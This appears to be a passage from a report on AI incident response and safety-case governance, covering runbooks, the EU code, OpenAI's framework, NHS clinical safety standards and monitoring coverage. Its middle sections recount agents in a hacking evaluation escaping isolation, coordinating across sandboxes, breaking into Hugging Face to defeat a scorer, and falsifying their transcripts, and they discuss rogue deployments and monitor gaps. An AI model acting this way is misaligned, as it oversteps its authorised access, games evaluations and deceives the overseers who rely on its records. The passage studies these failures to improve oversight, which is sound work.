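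Up to 54 days passed before OpenAI noticed, and another 29 before it told Services Australia, which ran the portal. The agent had long since finished, so it was too late to stop it. But Services Australia could not repair the weakness until it knew about it, and someone with worse intentions could have found it in the meantime.

OpenAI sent the warning to an email address for tips from the public. Services Australia's security staff opened it almost 36 hours later, during a daily check of the inbox. They confirmed the weakness on 15 September and took the portal offline at six that evening, 88 days after the breach. Most of the delay was OpenAI's, but the last five days were the agency's. A telephone number for the agency's 24-hour security centre would probably have cut those five days by a day and a half.

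Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, explained the delay to an Australian parliamentary inquiry in October. In testimony quoted in Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, he said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts before it contacted anyone. He also agreed that the breach might never have come to light if OpenAI had not sent the email. Kwon told the inquiry that OpenAI had learned "it is better to inform even with partial information". People naturally want to wait for the facts, so a runbook should set a deadline for sending the notice rather than for finishing the diagnosis.

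OpenAI says it now does this. Kwon testified that the company monitors models in real time during training and that it had notified the government of New South Wales of another hack within 48 hours, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. Like the September figures, these claims of improvement come from the company itself.

The case also shows why the runbook has an entry for evidence. OpenAI could find the breach in August only because it had kept records of what its agents did in June. Reading such records so late is expensive. Information Age reports that the company was spending more than $500,000 a day and using some 7,000 dedicated processors to have its models search about 50 petabytes of data for other incidents.

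### What it costs to stop

Pausing a system costs money, and most alerts don't justify it. A rough rule is to pause when

*p* × *L* > *C*

where *p* is the chance that the alert is real, *L* is the loss that a pause would prevent, and *C* is the cost of pausing. If a pause costs $100,000 and the incident would cost $10 million (both figures are invented), staff should pause whenever *p* is above 1%. Among alerts just above that level, 99 pauses in 100 will turn out to have been unnecessary. A manager who judges the on-call team by how many of its pauses were necessary will therefore teach it to wait too long.

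Alert overload is another drawback, though OpenAI's earlier monitor produced a manageable number of alerts. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that the monitor ran for five months over tens of millions of internal coding sessions and raised no alerts of the highest severity. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate-severity alerts, many of them from the company's own deliberate tests. That averages about seven alerts a day, which would take one person a little over three hours to review at half an hour each. If OpenAI made the monitor sensitive enough to raise 10 times as many, it would need more than four people reading alerts full-time every day, and nearly everything they read would be harmless.

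O'Brien and colleagues suggest matching the response to the strength of the alert, with a low threshold for filtering a model's output and a high one for shutting it down. This helps more when harm builds gradually than in a fast incident, where staff who begin with the mildest restriction may use up the time budget before they reach one that works.

When a developer stops a model that has customers, the greatest harm is the loss of service. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days, but O'Brien and colleagues note that hardly anyone had come to depend on either. A model that thousands of companies have built into their products is much harder to withdraw, and in some industries an outage could endanger lives. Developers may also have promised customers a minimum uptime. O'Brien and colleagues want contracts to make an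 exception for safety stops, so that nobody has to choose between breaking a contract and restarting a dangerous model. They also want critical customers to have a backup ready, such as an older model, ordinary software or a person.

Monitoring uses computing power even when it never leads to a pause. OpenAI estimates the amount at roughly 20% of the computing power used to run the models being monitored. The Next Web notes that the company did not say what share of its total computing this covers. OpenAI also acknowledges that its new security requirements brought "great cost and delays" to its frontier research.

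A developer that stops a deployment may lose customers to one that doesn't, so even a company that has practised its response has a reason to set its triggers too high. O'Brien and colleagues have no firm solution, but one idea they mention comes from shipping, where owners pool large losses through a mutual insurance club. AI developers could do the same, so that when one had to withdraw a model, the others would cover part of the cost. The club would need rules to keep out companies that wanted the cover without taking precautions.

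## What rules require developers and deployers to pass on

A law can weaken a developer's reason to set its triggers too high, because it also binds competitors. How much it helps depends on what it requires. For the invented company whose agent maintains a customer database, a rule could require only a runbook, which the company could write in an afternoon without ever staffing the on-call rota. A rule could also require a working procedure, with an engineer on call who follows the runbook. Or it could require proof that the procedure works, with drills or past alerts showing that the engineer stops the agent in time.

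### The European code

The European Union's AI Act places duties on developers of general-purpose models, and the voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) gives them one way to comply. Its safety and security chapter sets out what signatories should do about models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones.

Under the commitments reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*, a signatory must create a Safety and Security Model Report for the EU's AI Office before putting such a model on the European market, and must keep the report up to date. It must monitor the model after release, define who is responsible for the risks at every level of the company, and give those people adequate resources. It must also track serious incidents and report them without undue delay. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown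 University, notes that the risk process must run before release and again before a significant update.

Most of these commitments are working procedures, and signatories must document how they carry them out. These records are some evidence that signatories follow the procedures, but a log of punctual review meetings would not show that the reviewers could recognise a dangerous change. The Code states that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the AI Act. The public sees less than the AI Office, because signatories publish only summaries of their reports, and only "as necessary".

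Outside checks depend largely on the European Commission. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the duties took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission was not due to start demanding information, seeking access to models or ordering recalls until 2 August 2026. For the first year, it therefore could not use those powers to check whether developers were complying.

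### When OpenAI redoes an assessment

OpenAI (2026) published its Frontier Governance Framework in May to explain how it meets the Code and California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53). Once the company has recorded its justification for accepting a model's risks, it can update the Model Report in two ways.

Reassessment can depend on somebody noticing that the justification may have failed. OpenAI gives three examples of what could prompt one: further training materially changes what the model can do, new uses or integrations into OpenAI's systems materially increase the risk, or a serious incident occurs. The public text sets no deadline for the reassessment.

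The other way is a review every six months, when OpenAI decides whether to update the reports on its most capable models. It considers an update unnecessary if the model's capabilities have not materially changed since the last one, if it plans to release a more capable model in less than a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe or safer under the Code.

The exemption for unchanged capabilities is a serious gap, because most operating assumptions can fail without any change in the model. Suppose a justification assumes that a monitor reviews every agent session, and in March an engineer launches a product without connecting it to the monitor. The model's capabilities haven't changed, so OpenAI could complete its September check without updating anything. OpenAI would still have to act if somebody reported the missing connection, since its examples include new uses, but a periodic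 check is meant to find problems nobody has reported. The exemption for an imminent release is also weak, because release dates slip and the older model may stay in service after the new one arrives.

Between full assessments, OpenAI "may" but is not required to run lighter evaluations when it updates a model or suspects that the model's risks have changed.

The framework also has a narrow scope. It covers models that OpenAI has deployed externally, but it covers internal use only "in some cases", where the risk is that a model gets around oversight. It defines severe harm to include contributing to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. The Medicare breach involved an internal agent and did not cause harm on that scale, so a similar incident might never lead to a new Model Report.

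OpenAI's AI Safety Incident Response Plan, outlined in the framework, covers more kinds of incidents than the law requires OpenAI to report. Staff contain the incident, find its cause, and check whether California's law or another rule requires a report to the authorities. Afterwards they may hold a retrospective "if needed".

OpenAI has committed to reviewing its framework at least every 12 months and publishing material changes, with its reasons, within 30 days. But it has set no deadline to finish reassessing a model whose safety case has failed.

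### Two handovers

An operating assumption often has to reach people outside the organization that made it. For example, a hospital might buy a note-taking tool from a supplier that rents the underlying model from an AI developer. If the developer assumes that a person reads whatever the model writes, the developer has to tell the supplier, and the supplier has to tell the hospital.

In the European code's transparency chapter, developers commit to giving relevant information to suppliers, the companies that build the model into their own systems, and to keeping that information current. Free and open-source models are exempt unless they pose systemic risk. The commitment binds only the developer, so receiving a list of conditions does not commit a supplier to meeting them or to telling its customers about them.

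Much of what a supplier must tell a customer depends on their contract. Legal 500's *Managing AI After Approval* (2026) warns that existing contracts may not entitle the customer to adequate notice when a supplier substitutes a new model or widens its access to customer information. A customer may also need a contractual right to the supplier's technical records to investigate an incident. The commentary advises customers to keep every change notice together with their decision about it. This takes very little effort and lets a customer establish later which model it approved.

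### England's paired standards

The National Health Service (NHS) in England goes further by giving duties to the organisation that receives the product. Its safety standard DCB0129 applies to the manufacturer of a health IT system, and the matching standard DCB0160 applies to the hospital or other body that deploys it. Each organisation must appoint a clinician trained in digital safety as its clinical safety officer and write a clinical safety case. A hazard log supports the safety case by listing the ways the system could harm patients and the controls against each.

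Shahidipour (2026), in *DCB Standards vs ISO 14971*, explains that under the DCB standards the manufacturer must send the hospital its safety case report and tell it about any "transferred" controls, which are safeguards the manufacturer relies on the hospital to provide. The hospital must assess these controls, put them in place, and look for risks of its own, such as those from a change in workflow or a connection to another system. A manufacturer can use one safety case for all its customers, but each hospital needs its own. Under ISO 14971, the international risk management standard for medical devices, a manufacturer can keep its risk file private as long as it discloses the remaining risks.

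Concentric, which makes non-AI software for recording patients' consent to treatment, documents the safety controls it passes on to healthcare organisations. In its *Clinical safety case report* (2025), between ten and twelve hazards include controls that the healthcare organisation should provide, depending on which other systems it connects. The company tags these hazards in its log, and its *DCB0160 Clinical Safety Case Report addendum template* has a section for the hospital to fill with a copy of the controls for those hazards.

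This is a good way to stop a control from getting lost between two documents, but a hospital could fill in the section without telling anyone on the wards. NHS England's *Clinical safety*, a page about a national programme for exchanging bookings and referrals, requires suppliers and care providers both to copy transferred risks into their own hazard logs and to implement the mitigation.

The standards have less legal force than their wording suggests. NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* explains that health bodies need only "have regard to" the current versions, although Shahidipour describes them as mandated by law. Parliament has strengthened the powers behind the standards. Since July 2025 the wording in the law has been "must comply", and since February 2026 the law has allowed similar duties for IT suppliers. NHS England expects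 to use these powers when it revises the standards. NHS Digital's *Clinical Risk Management* gives 11 September 2026 as the closing date for the consultation.

AI is one reason for the revision. The current versions date from 2018, and NHS England concedes that they do not adequately address the risks of AI. Shahidipour notes that they also do not apply to software inside a physical device, such as an insulin pump, or to medical software that is separate from any health IT system. An AI symptom checker could therefore be covered if it is part of a hospital's records system but not if it is a separate app.

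### A wrong diagnosis in the notes

NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* warns that AI scribes, which listen to consultations and draft the doctor's notes, may record a hypothetical remark as a confirmed diagnosis. For instance, a scribe might record diabetes as a diagnosis after a patient mentions that her sister thinks she might have it. The scribe may also leave out critical information or have difficulty with an accent.

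The supplier can make such errors rarer, but the last control is a doctor who reads the draft before it enters the patient's record, and only the hospital can make sure that this happens. NHS England tells hospitals to train users, have them review and approve the output, and audit the notes. It also wants hospitals to collect and analyse monitoring data independently of the manufacturer. A trial may last no more than four months and does not exempt the supplier from compliance.

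NHS England's *Using AI-enabled ambient scribing products in health and care settings* makes the user accountable for the accuracy of each note. The user must check each one soon enough for a meaningful review and correct any mistakes before the information goes into the record. If the scribe has translated the consultation, someone who understands the language may need to check it too.

So the assumption is written down and has an owner. But it has no measured limit, because the guidance sets neither an acceptable error rate for approved notes nor a minimum time for reading them. NHS England does list automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily, among the risks that hospitals must reduce. This is probably how the control would fail in practice:

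errors reaching the record = *e* × (1 − *k*)

where *e* is the share of drafts with a serious error and *k* is the share of those errors that the doctor catches. In an invented example, the scribe makes a serious error in two of every 100 drafts. A doctor who reads carefully catches 90% of them, which leaves two wrong notes in 1,000. At the end of a long clinic the same doctor skims the drafts and catches 30%, which leaves 14. The doctor clicks "approve" either way, so a hospital that measures only the share of notes approved will get 100% in both cases.

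An audit could show whether doctors are reading the notes carefully or skimming them, but a small one often won't. If the hospital checked 100 approved notes a month against the recordings, it would find no errors about one month in four even when the doctors were skimming. It could take a larger sample, or measure how long each draft stays open before approval. The audit also depends on the recordings being kept, and NHS England suggests asking suppliers how long they keep audio and transcripts for audit. Without the audio, an auditor can see that a note says diabetes but not whether the diagnosis was confirmed in the consultation. Keeping recordings longer reduces patients' privacy, so the hospital should decide how long to keep them before it buys the product.

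A hospital that finds a pattern of errors has information that other customers need. Manufacturers of scribes that count as medical devices must by law report serious incidents to the regulator, but NHS England only "encourages" hospitals to report safety concerns to the manufacturer and the regulator. Hospitals also can't rely on NHS England to have tested the product, because suppliers certify themselves for its national registry and NHS England checks only that their submissions are complete.

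### What hospitals hold on file

For *Digital Health Technology Compliance With Clinical Safety Standards*, Oskrochi, Roy-Highley and colleagues used freedom-of-information requests to find out how many products in use had the two safety cases. In February and March 2025 they wrote to 239 NHS organisations in England, which were hospital and other trusts and the regional boards that plan local services. Of these, 204 (85%) replied, and 178 reported how many products they had in use, 14,747 in total. A product that 50 hospitals use counts 50 times, because each hospital needs its own safety case. The figures cover all digital health products without separating out AI, so they cannot show how well hospitals assure AI in particular.

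| Safety cases the organisation reported | Share of deployed products |
|---|---|
| The manufacturer's and its own | 17.3% |
| The manufacturer's only | 8.7% |
| Its own only | 4.6% |
| Neither | 70.1% |

The shares add up to slightly more than 100% because not every organisation answered every question. Each share is based on about 8,500 to 9,300 products. The headline claim that more than 10,000 products lack documented assurance is extrapolated from the 5,982 that organisations reported.

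These results suggest roughly where the handover fails. When an organisation held the manufacturer's safety case, it had also written its own about two-thirds of the time (17.3 out of 26). But for roughly three-quarters of products, organisations had no record of the manufacturer's safety case, so they had no list of transferred controls to work from. One organisation replied that it didn't request the safety case when buying IT, because suppliers should provide it by default, and didn't record it either. In a case like this, nobody can tell whether the supplier never wrote the safety case, never sent it, or sent it to someone who didn't keep it.

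A missing safety case does not show that a product is dangerous. Some of these systems have run for years without a known problem, and poor filing may make assurance look rarer than it is. Organisations also disagreed about what to count, with one trust reporting three products and another 1,115. But Oskrochi and colleagues did not assess the quality of existing safety cases. They know of some that were barely altered templates, some that hospitals had adopted from elsewhere without adapting, and some that nobody had updated after the system changed. Two of the researchers sell clinical safety services, which gives them an interest in the result, though the figures came from the organisations.

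Full assurance is possible, since thirteen organisations reported it for everything they used, including one with 50 products. But most organisations have few people to do the work. *Due to lack of safety architecture to support envisaged digital transformation*, a BMJ Group press release about a follow-up study, reports that trusts had the equivalent of 1.3 full-time safety officers on average. The average trust in the original study used 107 products, or about 82 per officer. At 220 working days a year, an officer has less than three days a year for each product to read the supplier's safety case, check the transferred controls and review any updates. The real figure is probably lower, because many officers do this work alongside another job. Officers typically qualify after 9 to 12 hours of training.

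### Documents, procedures and proof

The table lists what each set of rules or commitments requires. OpenAI wrote its own framework to meet the European code and California's law.

| Source of the duty | Document | Working procedure | Proof that the procedure works |
|---|---|---|---|
| European code | Model Report, kept up to date | Monitoring after release, assigned responsibilities, incident reporting | Records of implementation. The Commission can ask for information and access to models |
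| OpenAI's framework | Justification for accepting the risks, with conditions under which it may fail | Six-monthly decision on updates, incident response plan | Outside audits of security controls. No test of the incident plan mentioned |
| DCB0129, for manufacturers | Hazard log and safety case report, shared with the hospital | Risk management that continues after changes and incidents | No central check on compliance |
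| DCB0160, for hospitals | The hospital's own hazard log and safety case | Transferred controls put in place | No central check on compliance |
| NHS England's guidance on AI scribes | Safety case, hazard log and monitoring plan | User review of notes, staff training | Continuing audits, using data independent of the manufacturer's |

The guidance on scribes comes closest to requiring proof that doctors catch errors, because its audit compares notes with recordings. But it is only guidance, and each hospital decides how large the audit should be and what result would make it stop using the product.

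OpenAI already pays for evidence in one area, security. Outside auditors carry out SOC 2 Type II examinations, which test whether a company's controls were well designed and worked over a period of months. OpenAI also hires people to try to break into its systems. It could have its safety procedures examined the same way. An auditor could choose 20 serious alerts at random from the past year, compare each response time with OpenAI's half-hour limit, and then ask for signed records of drills, much as British nuclear licences require signed reports of maintenance tests.

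## Assumptions that never reached operations

Many assumptions never become procedures, so an audit of alerts and drills misses them. Sometimes nobody writes the assumption down. Sometimes the people who should keep it true get a description too vague to act on. Sometimes everyone knows the assumption, but nobody checks whether it holds.

The examples below may not have had formal safety cases. A missile battery, a hacking test and a monitoring programme all depend on conditions of use, and those conditions can fail whether or not anyone has set them out in a structured argument.

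### A warning without a number

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit an American barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 soldiers. The Patriot battery guarding the nearby air base did not fire at it. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by the US Congress's audit office, traced the failure to a small timekeeping error in the battery's computer.

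When a Patriot's radar finds a missile, the computer uses the missile's speed and the time to predict where it will be next, then searches only that area, known as the range gate. The clock counted tenths of a second from the moment the computer started, and the software converted that count into seconds. A tenth can't be written exactly in binary, just as a third can't be written exactly in decimals. The computer's registers held only 24 bits, so each conversion lost a little precision.

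The figures in GAO's report imply a loss of about 0.0000000954 seconds per tick. An hour has 36,000 ticks, which makes the error 0.0034 seconds. After 100 hours it is

3,600,000 × 0.0000000954 ≈ 0.343 seconds

A Scud covers several hundred metres in that time. The table shows GAO's figures for the error and the distance. The last column scales up a measurement Israeli forces made after eight hours.

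| Hours since the last restart | Clock error (seconds) | Shift in the range gate (metres) | Shift as a percentage of the gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 | 2.5% |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 | 20% |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 | 50% |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 | 120% |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 | 250% |

(The distances imply a missile speed of about 2,000 metres a second. GAO's text gives 3,750 miles an hour, which would make the last shift about 575 metres. The radar would have been looking in the wrong place either way.)

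The Army had what it needed to work out a limit two weeks before the attack. It received the Israeli measurement on 11 February. A Patriot cannot track a Scud once the gate has shifted by 50%, and the shift grows in proportion to time, so the limit is

8 hours × 50 ÷ 20 = 20 hours

GAO found that Army officials never did this calculation. They thought the Israeli case was unusual because they assumed other users weren't running their Patriots for eight hours at a stretch. They corrected the software and released the new version on 16 February. On 21 February they sent users a message warning that "very long run times" could shift the range gate and that a software change was coming.

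The message didn't define "very long", so crews had no number of hours to check against their logs. Officials told GAO they had presumed that nobody would run a battery long enough for it to fail, so they saw no need for more detail. The Patriot's designers had expected it to stay in one place for only a few hours, and by that standard 20 hours is very long. A crew guarding an air base from a fixed position might have supposed that the phrase meant weeks. By 25 February the battery at the air base had been running for more than 100 hours, five times the limit, and its crew could have read the warning without realising that it applied to them.

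The corrected software reached Dhahran the day after the attack. Until then, "restart the computer every eight hours" would have been a usable instruction, and shorter than the warning. Restarting took 60 to 90 seconds and reset the clock to zero, so the shift would never have gone much above 20%. Three restarts would have left a battery unable to fire for at most four and a half minutes a day. Commanders might have disliked even that in wartime, but six batteries protected Dhahran's airfields and ports, and the batteries could perhaps have been restarted one at a time. Crews would have needed only a watch to follow the instruction, and wouldn't have had to understand binary fractions.

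American commanders also had little data of their own. They had portable recorders that could have captured the system's performance, but they didn't use them for fear of causing a shutdown. The Army learned of the shift only because Israeli commanders did use recorders. Even without recorders, the officials who assumed that the American batteries had been running for less than eight hours could have checked by asking.

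### Assumptions nobody seems to have written down

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 while taking a test called ExploitGym. Each task gives an agent software with a known flaw and requires a working attack on it. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI says it ran the test without the classifiers that normally block dangerous cyber activity because it wanted to measure the models' full capabilities. That is sensible to measure, but with those safeguards off, safety depended mostly on keeping the agents isolated. In later experiments, OpenAI found that a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure during the test could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the software and instructions that customers get.

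OpenAI lists the risks that its network controls were intended to address: uncontrolled outbound traffic, prohibited destinations, and too little visibility into what a model did on the network. The list does not mention contact between agents. Yet OpenAI did mean to keep the agents apart, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), and it may have recorded that assumption in an internal document. The sandboxes shared a service that, as METR understands it, was not explicitly designed to keep users separate. About 1,200 agents found one another and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

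The omission matters because a risk estimate for one agent is a poor guide to the risk from a group. Suppose, for illustration, that each agent has a one in 1,000 chance of finding a way out of its sandbox. If 1,200 agents work alone, about one will escape on average. There is a 70% chance that at least one finds a way out, and if the agents can share what they find, all 1,200 may then be able to use it. METR reports that the agents reached milestones together that none could have reached alone, often because some ran experiments that could have made them fail their own tasks.

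OpenAI also relied on the tasks being possible. ExploitGym's creators had said that some might not be, and OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. Those 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. Some of them may be possible but very hard. Still, when a developer trains a model to persist and then gives it a task it cannot do by permitted means, only forbidden means could work.

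If somebody had written down the assumption that every task has a solution, a colleague could have checked it against the creators' caveat and the past scores. OpenAI could then have removed the doubtful tasks or let agents report a task as impossible. Removing them makes new capabilities harder to detect, because the tasks that no model has solved are also the ones most likely to reveal one.

The agents also made a mistaken assumption. METR found that they had worked out how to produce the answers their tasks required, but believed the scoring software would also check how they had obtained them. As METR understands it, OpenAI had never built such a check. METR concludes that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so that they could defeat the check, while OpenAI's report puts more weight on agents looking for solutions online. If METR is right, hiding the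 answers better would not have removed the reason for the attack.

Investigators and monitors also assume that the record of an agent's actions is accurate. METR found that agents had researched ways to alter their own transcripts, and that about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated contained successful, small-scale falsification. OpenAI writes that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors ultimately see. These statements are hard to reconcile unless they refer to different logs. In any case, a company that relies on transcripts should compare a sample of them with a record that the agents cannot access.

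### Isolation that had already failed

OpenAI's design for the environment included the written assumption that these agents could not reach the internet freely. Some workloads were allowed limited browsing, but those in the incident had no direct internet access. OpenAI also had security testing in place, although its report describes no attempt to break out of this environment before the incident. Staff had evidence on three occasions that the isolation was failing.

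| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI's staff saw or did |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Reached the internet from a training run | Around this time, an internal team noticed forbidden internet access and messages between agents |
| 27 June | Probed the internal network during an ExploitGym run | An alert fired. On-call staff traced the activity to the test and advised that it need not stop |
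| 4–5 July | Overloaded a shared service until it failed | Responders found that agents had gained administrator control of the service. They took it offline and blocked the routes they knew about |
| 7 July | | Cyber evaluations resumed |
| 8 July | Reached the internet again and set up a new message board | |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | |
| 16–17 July | | Hugging Face disclosed a break-in, and OpenAI contacted it as a customer to ask about its own data |
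| 19 July | Gained wide access to OpenAI's own research systems | An alert fired |
| 20 July | | OpenAI connected its agents to the break-in, told Hugging Face and stopped the test |

The on-call staff in June drew the wrong conclusion from the right evidence. OpenAI does not explain why, but a likely reason is that a hacking test is supposed to produce activity that looks like hacking, so an alert during one is easy to dismiss as a benign positive. The team running the test could have prevented this by listing beforehand the machines the agents were allowed to attack. Activity anywhere else would then have counted as a breach of isolation, however normal it looked for a hacking test.

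OpenAI seems to have decided to resume on 7 July because engineers had closed the routes they had found. Early attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt service failed, but within about a day of the restart, agents had reached the internet through a flaw that nobody had known about. No test can prove that no unknown flaws remain, so it would be unfair to expect that proof from OpenAI. But it could have started with a few agents and had somebody watch the outbound traffic closely for the first few days.

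A team at OpenAI noticed the messages between agents in May, and responders identified the message board in June. Yet OpenAI writes that in early July the board's existence and significance "were not apparent to leaders responsible for incident detection and response". If OpenAI had treated isolation as an operating limit, with a named owner and no unapproved connections allowed, staff would have had to report each of the three discoveries to the owner as a breach. The company has since said that it will define which behaviours staff must escalate and who can decide to pause a run.

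OpenAI monitored its infrastructure for events such as network probing, outages and unusual account use. It also had monitors that read a model's reasoning, but these focused on employees' use of coding agents, not on research runs, so they could not catch what OpenAI later found in a replay.

The alert of 19 July came eight days after the first break-in at Hugging Face, and OpenAI took another day to make the connection. The alert was triggered by agents' activity against OpenAI's own systems, which OpenAI says played no part in the attack, rather than by the break-in. Without that activity, Hugging Face might well have made the connection first, because its own investigation had turned up one of OpenAI's hostnames.

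The clean-up also depended on an unchecked statement. By 23 July, staff had reported that every workload using the family of research models involved was shut down. OpenAI then found another version from the same family, which had little traffic, and shut it down on 29 July. Confirming that everything has stopped requires a complete list of what was running, and OpenAI's list appears to have been missing this version for at least six days.

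### Two figures for monitoring coverage

In March 2026, OpenAI said it monitored 99.9% of its internal coding traffic for signs of misalignment. Most of the rest came from custom or local setups, which the company said it was working to cover.

Outside researchers from METR and Redwood Research later examined the monitoring system as it stood up to 21 July. CNA reports that they estimated about 75% to 94% of traffic from OpenAI's own agents running on GPT-5.5 or models at least as capable was "eligible for monitoring". They also found several weaknesses that could have let agents avoid the monitoring. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*, OpenAI says it has fixed those that affected its production safeguards, but the researchers have not verified this.

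The two figures have different denominators, so they don't show that coverage has collapsed since March or that the March figure was false. OpenAI's figure is a share of coding traffic, while the outside estimate is a share of agent traffic in general, but only from the stronger models. The numerators differ too. Traffic eligible for monitoring is presumably traffic that the monitor could examine, and it may have examined less.

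An invented example shows how both could be true. In one month, a company's agents run 1,000,000 coding sessions, and the monitor reviews 999,000 of them. The agents also run 200,000 sessions on research jobs, which nobody has connected to the monitor. The monitor therefore covers 99.9% of coding sessions but only 83% of all agent sessions, even though no one has switched anything off or misreported a number. If the strongest models are used more for research jobs than other models are, coverage of those models is lower still.

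The choice of denominator mattered most for safety. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were running research evaluations, so they probably did not count as coding traffic. OpenAI could have monitored every coding session in July without reviewing any of the attack. Even if the 99.9% figure was right, a reader who took it as a measure of how much OpenAI could see of its own models' activity would have been badly misled.

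An operating limit for coverage therefore has to specify its denominator, and the safest choice is every job in which a model can use tools. OpenAI's Control Room might provide that count for research jobs.

The limit also needs a definition of "monitored". A company could honestly count a session as monitored if the software could have examined it, if a lightweight filter scanned it, or if a strong model read all of it, but these are very different levels of scrutiny. Before relying on a coverage figure, a reviewer should ask to see what the monitor recorded for a few randomly chosen sessions.

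### What outsiders could confirm at four developers

Earlier in the year, METR had tried to assess how well several developers could control their own internal agents. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning, and shared non-public information about how they used and monitored AI internally.

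METR assessed whether agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs on its own without human knowledge or permission. It judged that they plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small one, but lacked the means to make it highly robust against security and monitoring. It expected the robustness they could plausibly achieve to increase substantially within months. The agents in July spent days coordinating an attack that nobody had authorised and that OpenAI did not detect. They were not quite a rogue deployment, because OpenAI had started their runs.

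METR ran its own evaluations of what the models could do. Whether a rogue deployment would succeed also depends partly on the developer's monitoring, and METR seems to have relied more heavily on what the companies told it about that. One exception was an embedded red-teaming exercise at Anthropic, which a member of Anthropic's staff had initiated separately. At the other companies, METR could have received a written claim that monitors covered nearly all traffic without anyone outside the company being able to measure the coverage.

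The terms of the pilot also limited what the public could learn. A company could withdraw without explanation at any point before it approved the use of its non-public information, so readers can't tell whether a fifth developer took part and left. Companies could redact or anonymise that information, and METR mentioned a redaction only if it was, in METR's view, highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. METR also left out some unflattering claims that it could not solidly defend and that had little bearing on its main assessment, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. As a result, readers can't tell from the report which of the four had the weakest monitoring.

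METR discloses all this and says that it stands by its conclusions. Unlike in its earlier arrangements, the companies had no right to approve the public report, though they received a draft a week before publication as a courtesy. The trade-off was probably worth making for a first attempt, since a stricter design might have attracted no participants. But a voluntary review on these terms can't do the job of the NRC's inspectors, who can record a violation even if the plant's owner objects.

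METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack had different limits. Two METR employees and a Redwood researcher spent six days at OpenAI and worked from about 1,300 transcripts. Each transcript was so long that the team had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents, which METR calls "often-unreliable". Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to look only at events from 7 to 13 July. METR says the agreed period was 26 June to 13 July, but nearly all the transcripts it reviewed date from 7 July or later.

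METR's remit did not include OpenAI's investigation or its planned fixes, and METR had not seen OpenAI's report before it came out. Outsiders have so far confirmed a good deal about what the agents did but much less about what the staff did. The account of the June alert, including the advice not to stop the test, comes from OpenAI. It is probably true, because a company has little reason to invent a warning it failed to act on. OpenAI's explanation of why its safeguards failed deserves more caution, because the company has to persuade people that it has fixed them.

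The Straits Times reports that OpenAI received 61 pages from the monitoring review, while METR and Redwood agreed to publish only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and the reviewers could not independently disclose what it had removed, although they had been able to do so in some earlier evaluations.

METR has since called for independent investigations into the causes of such incidents. According to The Decoder, the investigations would examine whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour and whether the developer's planned countermeasures would reliably address the causes. METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months.

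## Assumptions that stopped being true after approval

A company can write down an assumption, check it and give it an owner, and still end up relying on something false, because the assumption may stop being true after approval. Drift is the gradual movement of a system, its use or its safeguards away from what the safety case assumed. It is hard to spot because someone once checked the assumption and the approval is still on file.

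The company with the database agent could drift from its safety case in five ways. Its supplier could replace the model with one that behaves differently. An engineer could delete a monitoring rule that kept raising false alarms. More departments could start using the agent, until the person on call has too many alerts to read. A colleague's temporary exemption from the 15-minute hold could stay in place because nobody remembers to end it. Or the supplier could train its next model in a way that its own policy forbids, without noticing. Most of these changes would look like ordinary work to the people making them.

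### How sensible decisions weaken safeguards

Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, studied how a developer could lose control of its own coding agents. Losing control here means that people can no longer reliably constrain, audit, reverse or halt the changes AI makes to the company's systems in time to prevent serious harm. They analysed a generic developer based on company publications and laws, and gave it reasonable safeguards, including sandboxes, human review of code, and monitors that read the agents' reasoning.

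They used three methods from safety engineering. In Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis (STECA), analysts check a written plan to see who gives each instruction, what information they get back, and whether anything is missing. In Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), analysts take a single instruction, such as "stop the agent", and work out what happens if people never give it, give it wrongly, mistime it or withdraw it too soon. In the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM), analysts assume that nothing breaks and look for ways normal variation in several people's work could combine to cause an accident.

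The account of drift comes from FRAM. At the model developer, one group sets the agent's permissions, standing instructions, code review rules and alert thresholds. Over months, they adjust these under the same pressures, to get work done and to cut down on false alarms, so the safeguards loosen together. The table lists the adjustments Carlucci and colleagues describe. Its last column combines measurements they recommend with two additions, the planted test cases and the calibration date.

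| Adjustment | Why it seems reasonable | What the company loses | Reading that would show it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give the agent another exception to its permissions | A job is waiting | A limit on what the agent can reach | Number and age of exceptions |
| Delete a monitoring rule that has never caught anything real | It wastes analysts' time | The alert for a rare event | Share of planted test cases that the monitor still flags |
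| Keep the review rules as they are while agents write more code | Reviewers seem to be coping | Time to read each change | Agent-written changes per reviewer, and the quality of a sample of reviews |
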